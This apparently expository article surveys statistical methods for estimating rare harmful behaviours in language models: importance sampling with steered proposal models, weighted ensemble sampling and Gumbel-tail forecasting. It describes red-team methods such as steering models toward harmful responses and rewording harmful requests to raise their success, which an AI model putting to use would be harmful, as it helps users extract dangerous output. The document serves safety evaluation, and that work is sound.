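A behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 responses produces about 100 cases in a million, but an evaluator needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Measuring its rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 100 cases, and so about a million draws.

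The bound also depends on which prompts the claim covers. If an evaluator sends 100 prompts ten times each and never sees the behaviour, the average rate for those prompts is probably below 0.3%. For new prompts of the same kind, the rate could be as high as 3% if each prompt gives the same result every time.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures after release by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of requests. It used 9,000 responses per model, spread over 90 prompts. Even if users sent only those 90 prompts, a model with no failures in a sample of that size could still fail about 333 times per million responses.

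Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behaviour can be missed by checking only one response per request. They sent five open-weight chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The shares from 10,000 responses may be too high, because a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to about 63% of the requests.

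### The probability of one specified text

Suppose an evaluator worries that a model will tell users to borrow money for the bad investment plan. The evaluator supplies the response "Borrow all you can" and reads the token probabilities. In this invented example, they are 0.001, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 for the words, and 0.4 for ending the response there. Their product is 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000. The evaluator can get this figure from one pass through the model, but would need to sample about 250,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing this one at least once.

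This probability is a lower bound on the behaviour rate, because other responses may give the same advice. If 1,000 other wordings were each as likely as this one, the rate would be about 1.2%, so a tiny probability for one response is not evidence that the behaviour is rare. The evaluator can raise the bound by adding the probabilities of other complete responses that give the advice, but can't list them all.

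Without the token that ends the response, the figure would include longer responses that begin with the same words, such as "Borrow all you can is what a scammer would tell you". The probabilities also have to reflect the deployed sampling settings, including any top-p limit.

Jones and colleagues point out that their fixed sentence of chemical instructions does not cover an equally correct sentence that names the ingredients in the opposite order. They also measured the probability of the key word in that fixed sentence, given the words before it. This gives higher figures, but it is not a lower bound on the behaviour rate, because the model may almost never write those earlier words. It is relevant mainly when an attacker can write the start of the response.

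### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines random draws with token probabilities, and it covers wordings that the evaluator has not thought of. It has four steps:

1. Choose a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behaviour more often than the target model does.
2. Draw K responses from the proposal and have the judge label them.
3. For each response that shows the behaviour, divide its probability under the target by its probability under the proposal. This ratio is its weight.
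4. Add up the weights and divide by K.

As a formula, with P for the target and Q for the proposal:

estimated rate = (1/K) × Σ B(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x), summed over the K draws

If the proposal produces a response 500 times as often as the target does, each occurrence is weighted by 1/500, so the estimate is still unbiased.

In the following invented example, the target gives reckless advice in 1 of 1,000 responses, and there are only two ways to give it.

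| Response | Target | Proposal A | Weight with A | Proposal B | Weight with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 0.9990 | 0.500 | | 0.500 | |
| "Borrow money" | 0.0008 | 0.400 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| "Sell your house" | 0.0002 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0004 |

With proposal A, 100 draws contain about 50 reckless responses, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, with a standard error of 0.0001. Plain counting would need about 100,000 draws to be as precise.

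Proposal B produces just as many reckless responses but has very uneven weights. About 90% of the time, 100 draws contain no "Borrow money", and the estimate is about 0.0002, a fifth of the true rate. When "Borrow money" appears once, the estimate is about 0.008, eight times the true rate. The estimates average 0.001 over many repetitions, but an evaluator who runs the test once will get a badly wrong answer.

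A common check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With one "Borrow money" and 50 "Sell your house", it is about 1, because a single response dominates the estimate. But when "Borrow money" is absent, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is a reassuring 50. The check can't detect that the proposal missed a kind of response. If the proposal could never write "Borrow money", the estimate would stay near 0.0002 however many draws the evaluator made.

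Angell and colleagues built their proposals by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to make harmful responses more likely. To keep the weights even, they could blend the steered model's token probabilities with the target's, or switch to the target after the first few tokens. Blending ensures the proposal can produce any response the target can. After a switch, the proposal and the target are identical, so later tokens don't affect the weight.

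For most requests, 1,000 draws from the proposal gave about the same rate as 10,000 from the target. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison with 10,000 target draws left out requests for which those draws contained no harmful response, so it does not test the method on the rarest cases.

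A newer study, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to importance sampling. It proposes a method that draws only from the target. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the behaviour. It then copies responses in promising groups, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

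One test measured how often a small model produced toxic text when continuing a children's story. The rate was about 1.24 in 100,000, estimated from roughly a million plain draws. Liu and colleagues then gave each method 14,336 samples per run and repeated the runs with different random seeds. The table gives the results per 100,000 responses. The row for plain counting comes from the standard error formula.

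| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Weighted ensemble, most precise version shown | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Plain counting (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 |

By this measure, importance sampling was less precise than plain counting, but it returned zero in only about 10% of runs, whereas plain counting would do so in about 84%. The weighted ensemble was as precise as plain counting with about twice as many draws, but even its standard deviation was larger than the rate it was estimating.

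Liu and colleagues also reused samples after widening the definition of toxic text, with a different story prompt. Under the original definition, importance sampling with steering was 3% off. Under the widest definition, its estimate was 58% too low, while four versions of the weighted ensemble were 1% to 14% off. The proposal rarely produced the responses that the wider definition added, much as proposal B rarely produced "Borrow money". An evaluator who changes the criterion after importance sampling should therefore draw new responses.

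### Rare prompts

A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts cause it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt would make one particular token the model's most likely next token. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens. For each combination of model and prompt type, it uses 256 target tokens that the model produces at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. These rates came from running the models on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each method then had a budget of 65,536 model runs, too few for plain counting to find most of the target tokens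 even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over prompts instead of responses. They gave a higher probability to prompts that raised the target token's score, then weighted each prompt by its original probability divided by its new one.

The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, did not require finding a prompt that triggered the token. The better one recorded the model's activations on ordinary prompts, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records would yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

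Both approaches beat plain counting, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation can be useful, because importance sampling fails when triggering prompts are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but one can easily estimate that output's probability by treating outputs as random.

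Their ranking depends partly on the scoring. The score penalised a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and an estimate of zero would have received an infinite penalty. They avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an evaluator would not have those rates in practice.

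On the same models and prompts, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their method works in activation space and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 100,000. This method was less biased, but it ranked below the recombination method when the score penalised underestimates heavily. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of error is worse before choosing a method.

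None of this shows that the methods work for chat models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single unwanted token, and that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long texts or actions.

### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

Jones and colleagues tried to predict what would happen over many thousands of requests from tests on a few hundred. A test with no harmful responses can still be informative, because some prompts come closer to producing one than others. Their method has three steps:

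1. Estimate the behaviour rate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line: log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that often describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose the highest rate among 100 prompts is about 10⁻⁸, and the highest among 1,000 is about 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the highest rate is then about 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻³·⁴, or roughly 1 in 2,400, among 100,000.

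To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. Most forecasts used the probability of one specified sentence or its key word. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

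| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold rate | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one case | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

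In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17, but the highest rates were much larger in this experiment, which limited how big the errors could be.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, that the ten highest scores already belong to the extreme tail, and that the trend continues beyond the test. Attackers who adapt their prompts would violate the first assumption. The second may not hold in a small test, where another random set of prompts could also give a different trend line. The researchers tested the third only up to about a thousandfold increase in prompts, so forecasts for billions of requests remain unproven. They also gave no error bars for the forecasts.

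Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness by replacing the specified sentence with an importance-sampling estimate of the rate of harmful responses. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each and used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest rates in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but going from about 2,300 prompts to 5,400 hardly tests long-range extrapolation.

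Their results also show why the first assumption matters. Rewording one request raised the estimated rate of harmful responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 model from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A test set with only the original wording would have missed nearly all of that risk.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes another approach and trains the model itself so that Gumbel-tail forecasts of its risk become more accurate.

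### What each method needs

| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| Counting | Responses only |
| Probability of a specified text | Log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies |
| Importance sampling over responses | Token probabilities from both models, plus the model's weights if steering creates the proposal |
| Weighted ensemble | Control over unfinished responses, plus internal activations for the best results |
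| Wu and Hilton's methods | The model's weights, plus exact prompt probabilities for importance sampling |
| Forecasting | A rate for each prompt, from log-probabilities or repeated responses |

A company that develops a closed model can use all of these methods internally, but they are still harder to apply when the model reasons before answering. The probability of a specified final answer is then an average over reasoning traces, so it can't be computed in one pass. Angell and colleagues outline a version of importance sampling in which the weight covers both the trace and the answer, but they did not test it.

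Long traces could make the weights extremely uneven. If the logarithm of the probability ratio varies independently by about 0.1 per token, weights typically differ by a factor of about 3 after 100 tokens and a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens. Switching to the target model early would keep the weights more even, but the first few tokens of a trace may have little influence on the answer.

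Outside evaluators of closed reasoning models usually have only the responses. They can still count cases of the behaviour, and can make forecasts from the counts if enough prompts produce at least one case. The forecasting method can't use a prompt with a count of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Jones and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from 100 to 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced a case.

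Some methods search for rare prompts using only responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimated runaway responses, but its estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. An outsider who doesn't know what users send therefore can't turn those estimates into a rate for real use.

An evaluator who knows which prompts are risky can test them more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 0.1% of requests ask how to recover gambling losses, and the model gives reckless advice in 50 of 1,000 responses to them. These requests then contribute 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 cases per million responses overall. A random sample of 10,000 requests would include only about ten of them, and about 60% of the time none of those ten would get a reckless response. But the 50 per million excludes cases from the other 99.9% of requests. Even if 10,000 responses to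 those requests contained no cases, that would be consistent with up to 300 more per million.
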